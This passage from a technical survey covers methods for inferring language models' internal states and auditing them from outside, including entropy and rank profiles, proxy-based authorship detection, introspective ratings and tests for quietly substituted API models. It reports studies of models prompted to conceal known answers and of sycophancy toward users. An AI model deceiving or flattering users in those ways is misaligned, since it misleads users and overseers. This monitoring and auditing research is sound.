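An outsider with complete next-token distributions could compute only the last layer's entropy. Reading the other layers added 0.137, so the full profile contains information about the task that the final entropies lack. But anyone who can read hidden states can normally also read the task in the prompt. Both wordings of each request also appeared in training and test data, so the classifier may have recognised particular phrases. Entropy profiles would be more useful for detecting conditions that aren't stated in the prompt, and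 one jailbreak detector uses layer entropies.

It is harder to tell whether an answer is correct, and this cannot be determined from the prompt alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.67 and 0.74 across two models and three prompt styles. Ali and colleagues compared this with random guessing, but not with the probability the model gave to the option it chose, which requires only logprobs. They also did not test within subjects. If a model is good at history and poor at law, a classifier could beat chance just by telling history questions from law questions.

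### Does Entropy-Lens need access to the model?

The method of Ali and colleagues (August 2025) uses no gradients or fine-tuning, but it does need access to the model's internals, even though their abstract states that the results hold "without requiring gradients, fine-tuning, or access to model internals". The sample code in the appendix reads the hidden states of every layer and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to them. The output matrix has about 80 million weights in the largest GPT-2. The appendix also states that the method needs access to hidden states and the output layer.

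A customer who receives only logprobs can therefore estimate only the last value of the profile. A provider could compute the other values and return them, one number per layer for each token, without releasing any weights. The later abstract no longer includes the claim about internals.

### Belief-Trajectory Energy

Entropy depends only on how widely the probability is spread. Suppose the lens gives "Paris" 0.867, "Lyon" 0.117 and "a" 0.016 after one layer, and the next layer swaps the values for the two cities. The top prediction changes from "Paris" to "Lyon", but the entropy is 0.44 nats after both layers, so the entropy profile is flat.

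Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, measure the movement itself. For each token and each pair of neighbouring layers, they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lens distributions p and q:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σᵢ q(i) log(q(i)/m(i))

where m is the average of p and q. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and log 2, or 0.69 nats, if they have no tokens in common. For the swap between "Paris" and "Lyon" it is 0.32 nats. Averaging over all tokens in a response gives one value per layer, however long the response is.

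For small changes the divergence has a simple approximation:

JSD ≈ ⅛ Var(δ)

where δᵢ is the change in token i's logit, and the variance weights each token by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit contributes nothing, which is right because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Changes to unlikely tokens count for little. Raising the logit of "Lyon" by 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.0005 nats, while the same increase for "a" gives about 0.00008.

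The measure also captures changes that later layers reverse. If the prediction moves from "Paris" to "Lyon" and back, comparing only the start and the end shows no change, but the two steps add up to 0.65 nats. The measure does not record whether a layer narrows or widens the prediction, because the divergence is the same in both cases. An entropy profile does record this, so the two measures complement each other. Ying and colleagues did not compare them on the same task, so it is unclear how much measuring the movement adds in practice. Both measures also have the weaknesses of the logit lens. A large step may reflect a change in how a layer encodes information rather than in the prediction.

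Most of the experiments use a proxy model, an open model that reads text it did not write. An observer can therefore apply the method to a closed model, using only the proxy's activations. The main test used peer reviews of machine-learning papers, written by humans or by seven models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The proxy read each review together with the paper, and a simple classifier received the 32 layer averages. With Qwen 3.5 9B as the proxy, the classifier distinguished human from generated reviews with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.868 for the average logprob of the text under the same proxy.

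This comparison favours the new measure because the classifier learned from 2,947 pairs of reviews, while the average logprob involved no training. As with LOS-Net, some of the gain may come from training a classifier. Length does not explain the result, since it scored only 0.54 by itself and removing its influence from the profile changed AUROC by less than 0.001.

The profile could also be used to identify a review's author. A classifier choosing among humans and the seven models picked the right model for 91.3% of generated reviews. Adding statistics on how the values varied between tokens raised this to 95.6%. Most of the remaining errors were confusions between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

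The detector had trouble with newer models it had not seen in training. Ying and colleagues trained one version on reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Llama 3.1 8B as the proxy. On reviews by Claude Opus 5, its AUROC was 0.11, which means it usually rated them as more human than the human ones. With Qwen as the proxy, the AUROC was 0.72. Qwen's average surprisal was also 10.4% lower on generated reviews than on human ones, compared with 2.4% lower for Llama. The profile therefore depends on the proxy's training as well as on the text.

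Ying and colleagues also tried using the measure to gauge problem difficulty without training a classifier. They had Llama read official solutions and averaged the values for layers 12 to 19. This average correlated positively with difficulty on four benchmarks, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.66. But the result depends heavily on which layers are used. On StepGame, a set of spatial puzzles, the correlation was 0.65 for the middle layers and −0.91 for layers 24 to 31. Ying and colleagues say that only the middle layers correlate positively with difficulty on every benchmark, but their figures for layers 0 to 7 are also positive on every benchmark. Some of the effect comes from harder problems having longer solutions. On MATH-500, correcting for solution length reduced the correlation from 0.44 to 0.21.

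Training changes the profile even when the text stays the same. Fine-tuning Llama on 9,704 solutions to competition problems lowered its middle-layer values by 22% on MATH-500 and by 17% on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems. An operator might be able to detect retraining from such shifts, though the experiment did not test how reliably.

### Effective rank and participation ratio

Both lens-based measures change if a model's hidden states are rotated, even if its output stays the same. Effective rank and participation ratio don't change, because they describe how the hidden states vary, regardless of the coordinates. They also don't need the output layer.

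To compute them, a researcher takes the hidden states of N tokens at one layer, subtracts their mean and forms the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of the d numbers varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the hidden states vary mostly along a few directions. Writing sᵢ for each eigenvalue's share of the total variance,

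effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ)

participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = 1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²

Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy computed from shares of variance instead of token probabilities. Each measure gives an equivalent number of equally important directions. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and equals the number of eigenvalues if they are all the same. Dividing by the number of eigenvalues puts the result on a scale up to 1.

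If five eigenvalues are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first has a share of 0.5 and the others have 0.125 each. The entropy of these shares is 1.386 nats, so the effective rank is e^1.386 = 4.0, or 0.80 after dividing by five. The participation ratio is 8² / (16 + 4) = 3.2, or 0.64 after dividing by five.

The participation ratio and effective rank differ because each inverts a different average of the variance shares. Half of the variance lies in one direction with a share of 0.5, and the other half lies in four directions with a share of 0.125 each. The participation ratio uses the arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 0.125, which is 0.3125, and 1/0.3125 is 3.2. Effective rank uses their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25, and 1/0.25 is 4. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank.

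The gap widens when one direction dominates. If a single direction holds 90% of the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 2.8. The small directions barely affect the participation ratio, which would be almost the same if only a hundred of them shared that 10%.

This sensitivity matters because hidden states often contain a few outlier dimensions with very high variance. Belrose and colleagues found that two such dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance from there on. Either measure may therefore be low because of a few outlier dimensions.

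### Latent Performance Profiling

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, combine effective rank and participation ratio with entropy to profile a whole model. They run 100 texts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, through the model and take measurements every 10 tokens from 20 to 150. At each length, they average the next-token entropy over the texts and compute the other two measures from the last layer's hidden states. The profile consists of the lowest average entropy, which they call the entropy floor, and the highest effective rank and participation ratio. They divide entropy by its maximum to make models with different vocabularies easier to compare. The procedure takes two to four minutes per model on one GPU.

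The eight models profiled had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and included five Qwen 2.5 models, two Llama models and Mistral 7B. Larger models had lower entropy floors, with a correlation of −0.85 between the floor and the logarithm of the parameter count. With so few models, this estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about −0.97 to −0.36). Participation ratio and effective rank correlated less strongly with size, at −0.51 and −0.41.

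Qwen 3B and Mistral 7B had similar scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen's effective rank and participation ratio were much lower. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the hidden states on Alpaca texts, not on the reasoning tasks, so the difference doesn't support their conclusion that the two models reach their answers by different internal strategies. It does show that the profile can separate two models with similar scores on one benchmark. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly, also separates them, with scores of 64.7 for Qwen and 55.0 for Mistral.

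The links between the profile and benchmark scores are uncertain. Three measures and three benchmarks give nine correlations, and only the one between the entropy floor and BIG-Bench Hard was significant, with a p-value of 0.03. It would not remain significant after a standard correction for nine tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.006. But the other results are not evidence that the profile and the benchmarks are unrelated, because with eight models a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant. All nine correlations were negative, and seven were between −0.65 and −0.75.

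Size also complicates the comparison, because larger models tend to have both lower entropy floors and better scores. On TruthfulQA, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.80, but only −0.29 after controlling for size. One result survived this control. Models with a lower participation ratio and effective rank were better at continuing patterns of symbols, a task that Chakraborty and colleagues designed themselves.

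For an auditor who wants to recognise a model, a stable profile matters more than one that predicts benchmark scores. The table shows how similar the ranking of the eight models remained when the procedure changed. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, 0 means the two orders were unrelated, and −1 means the order reversed.

| Change in procedure | Entropy floor | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
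|---|---|---|---|
| 10 texts instead of 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 100 texts instead of 1,000 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Different collection of texts | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| The same, without measurements at 10 tokens | 0.76 to 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Mean or median over lengths instead of extremes | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
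| Minimum over lengths for every measure | unchanged | 0.64 | −0.31 |
| Outlier dimensions limited | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A hundred texts are enough for a stable ranking, but ten are far too few for the participation ratio. The participation ratio is therefore unpromising for a single short response, which supplies even fewer hidden states. Effective rank is the least sensitive to the choice of texts, but taking the minimum over lengths instead of the maximum partly reverses its ranking.

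A stable ranking also does not guarantee stable values. The same model's participation ratio differed by up to a factor of three between collections of texts, and Qwen 14B's fell from 0.007 to 0.004 as the number of texts grew. An auditor who receives one unnamed model has no ranking to use and can only compare its values with stored ones, which requires the same texts, the same number of them and the same lengths. Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure how often this comparison would identify the right model. They suggest watching for sudden changes in a deployed model's profile as an early warning, but did not test this.

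The profile uses only the last layer, and the middle layers were uninformative. In all eight models, both measures fell to their lowest possible value there, which means that almost all the variance lay in a single direction. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the middle layers compress the input into an abstract form, but outlier dimensions are at least as likely an explanation, given their effect on the covariance in Pythia. The check that limited outliers cannot decide between these explanations, because it was run on the last layer, where the largest dimension held only about 9% of the variance on average. Repeating it in the middle layers would show whether the models still differ there when a few extreme dimensions no longer dominate the variance.

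## How much of the internal state can be inferred from outside

Someone who cannot read a model's activations has to infer its internal state from text or logprobs. This can work because the model computes its outputs from its hidden states, so the outputs carry some of the same information, though never more than the hidden states do. Whether they carry enough varies widely between tasks and has to be measured.

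### Why outputs can stand in for activations

Take a model that must answer YES or NO. Its final hidden state h determines the margin m, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO:

m = u · h

where u is the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. If the model always picks the likelier of the two words, it answers YES when m is positive and NO when it is negative. Each step uses only the result of the step before. Any rule that predicts something from the answer can therefore be rewritten to use the margin, and any rule that uses the margin can be rewritten to use the hidden state. It follows that the best prediction from the hidden state is at least as good as the best from the margin, which is at least as good as the best from the answer. Villuri and colleagues derive this ordering from the data-processing principle: computing one signal from another can discard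 information but never add any.

In practice, a probe can still do worse than the margin. The ordering holds for the best possible predictors, and a probe trained on a few hundred examples may be far from the best. The ordering also applies to the final hidden state, whereas most probes read a middle layer at a single token, and later layers can still bring in information from other tokens.

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends only on the prompt, so a perfect logician could work it out without the model. A probe's score shows how easily a simple classifier can extract that answer from the model's computation.

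How much of the internal state an observer can infer depends on how much of the output they see. A model with a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens uses those numbers to compute one logit per token. An observer with all the logits and the output matrix could normally solve for the final hidden state, apart from rounding errors. The difference between the YES and NO logits gives only one weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, and the answer gives only the sign of that sum.

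### Where the verdict gets lost

Villuri and colleagues measured these losses on their 1,200 logic questions. They wrote 600 valid conclusions by wording each of 30 logical structures for 20 topics, and made 600 invalid ones by changing one element of each, for example by adding a negation or swapping two things. They tested the probe on each structure after training it on the other 29, so it could not succeed by recognising a structure it had seen in training. The table shows the results for three Qwen3 models.

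| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy if limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model answered YES every time because all of its margins were positive. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer switches. The new cut-off, a margin of 2.93, worked on structures not used to fit it. The median margin worked equally well as a cut-off, and finding it requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

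Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as the new cut-off. It brought the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but hardly changed the margin's AUROC (0.880 before, 0.893 after).

A text-only observer could do better than the text's AUROC of 0.500, which comes from one greedy answer per question. At a margin of 2.93, sampling between the two words at temperature 1 gives NO about 5% of the time. If the average margin is near 2.93, a conclusion one standard deviation below average would get NO about 9% of the time, and one a standard deviation above average about 3%. Asking each question a few hundred times should recover much of the ranking without logprobs.

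At 8B, the probe's advantage over the margin was 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is zero. The 8B model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO, which is a separate problem. The 4B model's hidden states still held some extra information, since the probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged.

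Even the 0.6B model's larger gap of 0.076 may overstate how much information was hidden from outside. Unlike the margin, the probe learned from labelled examples, so it could pick up typical signs of an altered sentence, such as a conclusion that sounds odd. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the 0.6B model's hidden states scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. The difference was much larger for invalid conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, where the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The hidden states therefore reflect the premises, but much of the overall score comes from the conclusion alone.

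The margin is also harder to use than one would expect from its AUROC, because the right cut-off depends on the prompt's wording. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Across the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUROC varied much less. An outsider can therefore often reuse the ranking with a new prompt but has to reset the cut-off.

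Arbitrary answer labels caused a different failure. When the 4B model was asked to answer B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but backwards. Changing the cut-off cannot fix this, but an observer with a few labelled examples would notice and could reverse the score.

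### Three explanations for an uninformative answer

If a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe helps explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | Margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUROC | High AUROC | A different cut-off |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High AUROC | Access to activations |
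| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

On the logic test, the 0.6B model is mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part. To check that the comparison could also give a negative result, Villuri and colleagues built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true final position of another ant, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether the statement is true. A probe given only the stated position scored 0.500.

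The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no information to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is wider than on the logic test, and it rules out the explanation that the probe merely recognised odd-sounding statements. Activations may help most when a model has computed part of an answer but does not yet use it reliably. That would fit the shrinking gap in the larger models. However, all of these tests used synthetic English questions and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

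### Free text and its surface

The logic and maze tests limit the answer to one word, so its length and style can't provide clues, but most studies of hidden knowledge let models write freely. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probe did.

Two language models judged whether each conclusion was correct and agreed on at least 99% of them. For the 4B model, the ten features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under a strict definition of correctness, and 0.970 and 0.837 under a lenient one. Combining the features with the hidden states did not help. The incorrect conclusions were mostly fragments or half-finished, so many of the errors were visible in the text.

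Poor labels can also make a probe look better than it is. When keyword overlap decided which answers counted as correct, the probe scored 0.856 and the features 0.870. But keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's wording and length, so any signal related to either will predict the label. The keyword method also counted 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, compared with 5.5% under the judges' strict definition.

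These results do not show that hidden states lack information about free answers. To show that hidden states add something, a study would have to compare them with several output signals combined. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* points out that earlier studies did not make this comparison.

### When activations add more

A model's outputs are a weaker substitute for its internal state if it gives a false answer with confidence. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tested this with Gemma 2 9B, prompted to conceal answers it knew. Two detectors had to distinguish these responses from honest answers to the same questions. One used the entropy, top-token probability and margin of the output, and the other searched the activations for the known answer.

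The output detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on the least confident false answers, higher than the internal detector's, but only 0.68 on the most confident. The internal detector stayed near 0.95 throughout. The test design explains some of the output detector's drop, because the test grouped false answers by confidence and the output detector relies on measures of confidence. The useful finding is the internal detector's stability. The test covered only one model and one way of making it deceptive.

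Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured what activations add to detailed records of behaviour. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. In each trial, the model read a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had already given it, followed by a reply in which the user disagreed. They measured how much the disagreement raised the odds that the model would reverse the verdict, compared with a neutral remark. They repeated this for 240 accounts to map where the model gives way.

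Two models trained from the same base can have quite different maps. Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model both come from Llama 3.1 8B, but on the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3 and only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai then tried to predict a released model's map from its relatives, which included the base model, a sibling (another released model from the same base) and two earlier versions of the model itself. One earlier version had just finished supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The other had also had preference training, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. For each relative, they first used its behaviour (its answer probabilities with and without pressure), then added its hidden states from three-quarters of the way through the network. The table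 gives the further reduction in prediction error as a share of the error left after using only the answers without pressure.

| Relative whose hidden states they added | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.07 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Sibling | at most 0.03 | 0.26 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (Instruct model) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| After preference training | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

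The behavioural data here already include exact probabilities, so the gains from adding hidden states go beyond what logprobs offer. These gains are small after preference training because behaviour alone had already removed most of the error. At 7B, the hidden states still removed about a quarter of the remaining error.

Some of the gain depends little on whether the models are related. When Huang and Cai repeated the analysis with hidden states from eight unrelated models, these also reduced the error. After they dropped the highest and lowest results, the largest remaining gain was between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on the target. Only the 32B siblings and the fine-tuned 7B version clearly exceeded this range. The unrelated models probably help because any capable model's hidden states encode the content of an account, which helps predict how other models respond to it. The gains also depend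 on the prompt format. The 7B sibling's hidden states gave no gain when the prompts labelled speakers as User and Assistant, but a gain of 0.30 when the prompts used the model's own chat format.

The experiment predicts one version's behaviour from another's, so it does not directly measure how much of a model's internal state can be inferred from its own outputs. For an auditor, the choice of version mattered more than access to hidden states. Behaviour after preference training predicted the released model's behaviour better than a sibling's behaviour and hidden states combined. In Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai used behaviour alone to pick out the 20% of accounts most sensitive to pressure. They identified 90% of these accounts using the version after preference training and 50% using a sibling.

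### Mapping hidden states from word associations

Researchers who can't access a model's activations can try to reconstruct their structure from many simple answers. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Associations to Activations*, using eight open models and 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a word with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Pairing every word with every other took about 1.6 million trials per model. In the free-association task, the model listed five associated words for each noun, and repeated this 126 times per noun.

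Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if the model gives similar responses to both, and as similar internally if their hidden states point in similar directions. Schiekiera and colleagues compared the two measures over 500,000 pairs of nouns and averaged the correlations over models, layers and ways of extracting the hidden states.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden-state similarities |
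|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, a fixed set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

Forced choice probably works better than free association because every word is compared with the same fixed set. In free association the response can be any word, so two related nouns may share few responses.

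Schiekiera and colleagues describe forced choice as recovering 58% of the alignment that the other models' hidden states achieve. That figure is the ratio of the two correlations. Squaring the correlations gives the variance explained, which is about 18% for forced choice and 55% for the other models, so the ratio is closer to a third. An outsider wanting a rough map of a closed model would do better to average the hidden states of several open models than to send the closed one a million questions.

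That average contains only what models have in common, but telling models apart depends on what is specific to each. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this by predicting similarities for nouns left out of the fitting. The word vectors, BERT and the other models together explained 57% of the variance on average, and forced choice added only about two percentage points. The gain was larger in some conditions, up to 16 points for Gemma 2 9B with hidden states averaged over ordinary sentences. The method recovers a stable map of word meanings, but it does not show what state the model is in during a particular response.

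### Reading one model's text with another

*READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from a proxy model to identify which model wrote a text. It works on responses to ordinary, varied requests, whereas fingerprints based on one-word answers need specially chosen prompts. Liu and colleagues collected answers from 50 open models to 500 requests of the kind that software agents send, mostly about programming. An unmodified proxy reads each answer, and READER averages the proxy's hidden states at four positions within the first 128 tokens. A linear classifier then turns this average into a probability for each of the 50 models.

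From a single response, READER identified the right model 31.0% to 42.4% of the time, depending on the proxy, compared with 2% for guessing. Classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, vectors designed to represent meaning, reached at most 11.9%. The proxy's size does not explain the difference, since an embedding model with 8 billion parameters scored 9.7% while a Qwen3 proxy of the same size scored 31.0%. Embeddings probably discard much of the style that distinguishes one model from another.

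To use several responses from the same source, READER averages the log probabilities for each candidate c:

S(c) = (1/K) Σₖ log q(c | xₖ)

where K is the number of responses, xₖ is the averaged hidden state for response k, and q is the classifier's probability. The candidate with the highest S wins. Suppose each response gives the true model a probability of 0.12 and its closest rival 0.08. One response favours the true model by only 1.5 to 1, but ten independent ones favour it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. With 50 responses, accuracy rose to between 70.0% and 84.0%, compared with at most 18.8% for sentence embeddings. Most of the remaining errors were between closely related models, such as different versions of Qwen3.

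READER measures the proxy's activations, which depend only on the text, so its evidence about the source is limited to what the text contains. It reveals nothing about the source's hidden states. The proxy makes differences in writing easier for a simple classifier to find, and more capable proxies did this better. Across nine proxies, accuracy on single responses correlated at 0.94 with the proxy's score on a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark.

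The signal was still detectable after half the words in each response were replaced by a redaction mark, with accuracy from 50 responses between 54.8% and 62.4%. A bigger obstacle for an auditor is that READER always chooses one of its 50 candidate models, even if the true model is not among them. Liu and colleagues treated the open models as closed ones but did not test any commercial closed models or providers that paraphrase responses to avoid detection.

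### Asking the model for a number

A third approach is to ask the model about its own state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, did this in 40 ten-turn conversations. They generated each conversation in full, then made a copy ending after each turn. At the end of each copy, they asked Llama 3.2 3B to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. No copy contained an earlier rating, so earlier ratings could not affect later ones.

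The ratings themselves were nearly useless because, with greedy decoding, the model used only 1.1 to 3.9 different values on average, depending on the concept. As in the logic test, the probabilities contained more information than the answer, so Martorell and Bianchi averaged the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the digits 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 7.2. If the probabilities for 6 and 8 are swapped, the average is 6.8, but greedy decoding returns 7 in both cases.

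They compared this weighted rating with the score from a probe for each concept. To build the happiness probe, for example, they had the model answer neutral questions while prompted to be either happy or sad, and took the difference between the average hidden states in the two cases. The probe's score measures how far the hidden states lie in that direction. They took the score from the response before the rating question, so the question could not influence it. The rank correlation between the score and the weighted rating ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest.

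These correlations could arise without any access to the internal state. A cheerful conversation may shift the hidden states towards "happy" and also lead the model to give a high rating, as an outside reader might. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi used steering, which meant adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden states while keeping the conversation the same. The ratings moved in the expected direction for all four concepts, so they depend on the internal state. Steering does not establish how much of the ordinary variation in ratings comes from that state and how much from the conversation's content. Having another model predict the probe's score from the same conversation would help separate the two.

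The approach worked well for some concepts in larger models and failed for others. The table gives the rank correlations from matched runs with three Llama models.

| Concept | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Interest | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Impulsivity | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Focus | −0.08 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

Martorell and Bianchi suggest that the failures may lie with the probes, which they had designed for the 3B model. Steering towards the "impulsive" end in the 8B model, for instance, lowered its impulsivity rating. But the 8B focus probe passed the steering test and still had a negative correlation.

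The method measures agreement between a model's rating and a probe, and the probe may respond to style or persona as well as to the emotion it is named for. The method also needs the probabilities of the digits, or enough repeated answers to estimate them. An outsider can compute the weighted rating for a closed model that returns logprobs. However, they could not tell from ratings alone that the 8B model's rating tracks its probe for interest but not for focus. Checking this requires access to the activations, and the results for the three Llama models suggest repeating the check for every model and concept.

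## Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An auditor can often tell from the outputs alone that a provider has quietly replaced a model. The replacement may be a smaller model or a quantised one, whose weights the provider has rounded to fewer bits to cut computing costs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could also hide the switch, for example by mixing the cheaper model's answers with the real one's. Research is also at risk, since *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) counted 187 academic papers that had used unofficial resellers of commercial models by December 2025.

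### Comparing two sets of responses

The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a reference. The reference may be a copy of the model's open weights on the auditor's machine, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Deciding whether the two sets of responses came from the same distribution is a two-sample problem.

The two sets of responses will differ even if the model is the same, because models sample their tokens at random. Counting identical responses doesn't help much, since two long answers from the same model rarely match word for word. The auditor therefore needs a measure of partial similarity, known as a kernel. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a very simple one, the share of positions at which two responses have the same token.

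Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

MMD = mean k(y, y′) + mean k(z, z′) − 2 · mean k(y, z)

Here k is the kernel, y and y′ are two different reference responses, and z and z′ are two different endpoint responses, all to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same distribution, a reference response resembles an endpoint response about as much as it resembles another reference response, and the MMD is close to zero. With several prompts, the test averages over them.

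Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "a small dog" and "a small cat", and the endpoint answers "a large dog" twice. The two reference responses agree in two of three positions (0.67), and the two endpoint responses agree in all three (1). The four pairs of one reference response and one endpoint response agree in two, two, one and one positions, an average of 1.5 out of three (0.5). The MMD is 0.67 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.67.

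The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether 0.67 is larger than chance would produce. If the same model wrote all four responses, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary. The test pools the responses, splits them at random into two new sets, recomputes the MMD and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. Four responses can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The original split gives 0.67 and the other two give −0.33 (the estimate can fall below zero by chance), so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible with four responses. Ten responses from each side allow 92,378 splits, enough for very small p-values.

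An auditor who can run the reference model freely can also draw both sets of samples from it and measure how large the MMD gets when the model hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each comparison in their main experiments.

The kernel determines which differences the test can find. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability. The models never give the same answer, but they use each word equally often at each position, so a kernel that counts matching positions gives an expected MMD of zero. A kernel that counts only exact matches would detect the difference from few samples, but it would need far more samples for long answers. Gao and colleagues found that the position-matching kernel detected more changes from small samples than any of the four alternatives they tried.

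### An audit of 31 Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tested their method on changes they made themselves. They had five Llama and Mistral models continue 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per response. They compared each original model with quantised versions and with a version that added a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With an average of 10 responses per prompt, or 250 in total, the median power was 77.4% at the 5% significance level. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which the researchers consider acceptable for serving a model.

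The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. This held even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor does not have to guess what a provider trained on. The test detected swaps to a different model more easily. Among 13 models, its power was 100% for every pair except some within the Llama family, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (75%).

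In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, which served four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Three of these passed with the Wikipedia prompts and failed only with coding or chat prompts. Gao and colleagues used these prompts only on the 8-billion-parameter models, so they may have missed failures among the larger ones. Each audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

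A failed test shows that two endpoints differ, but not why. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, with an MMD of 0.03 in both cases. That suggests a different model, but Perplexity's sample responses were also unusually alike, which an undisclosed sampling setting could cause even with the right weights. The MMD is also a poor guide to quality. It explained only 39% of the variation in the coding accuracy gap between pairs of endpoints.

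### Ranking responses against a reference

The MMD test sends each prompt several times, and a provider could notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API only once. They take 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and compare the API's response to each prompt with 100 responses from the reference model, which they run on their own machine.

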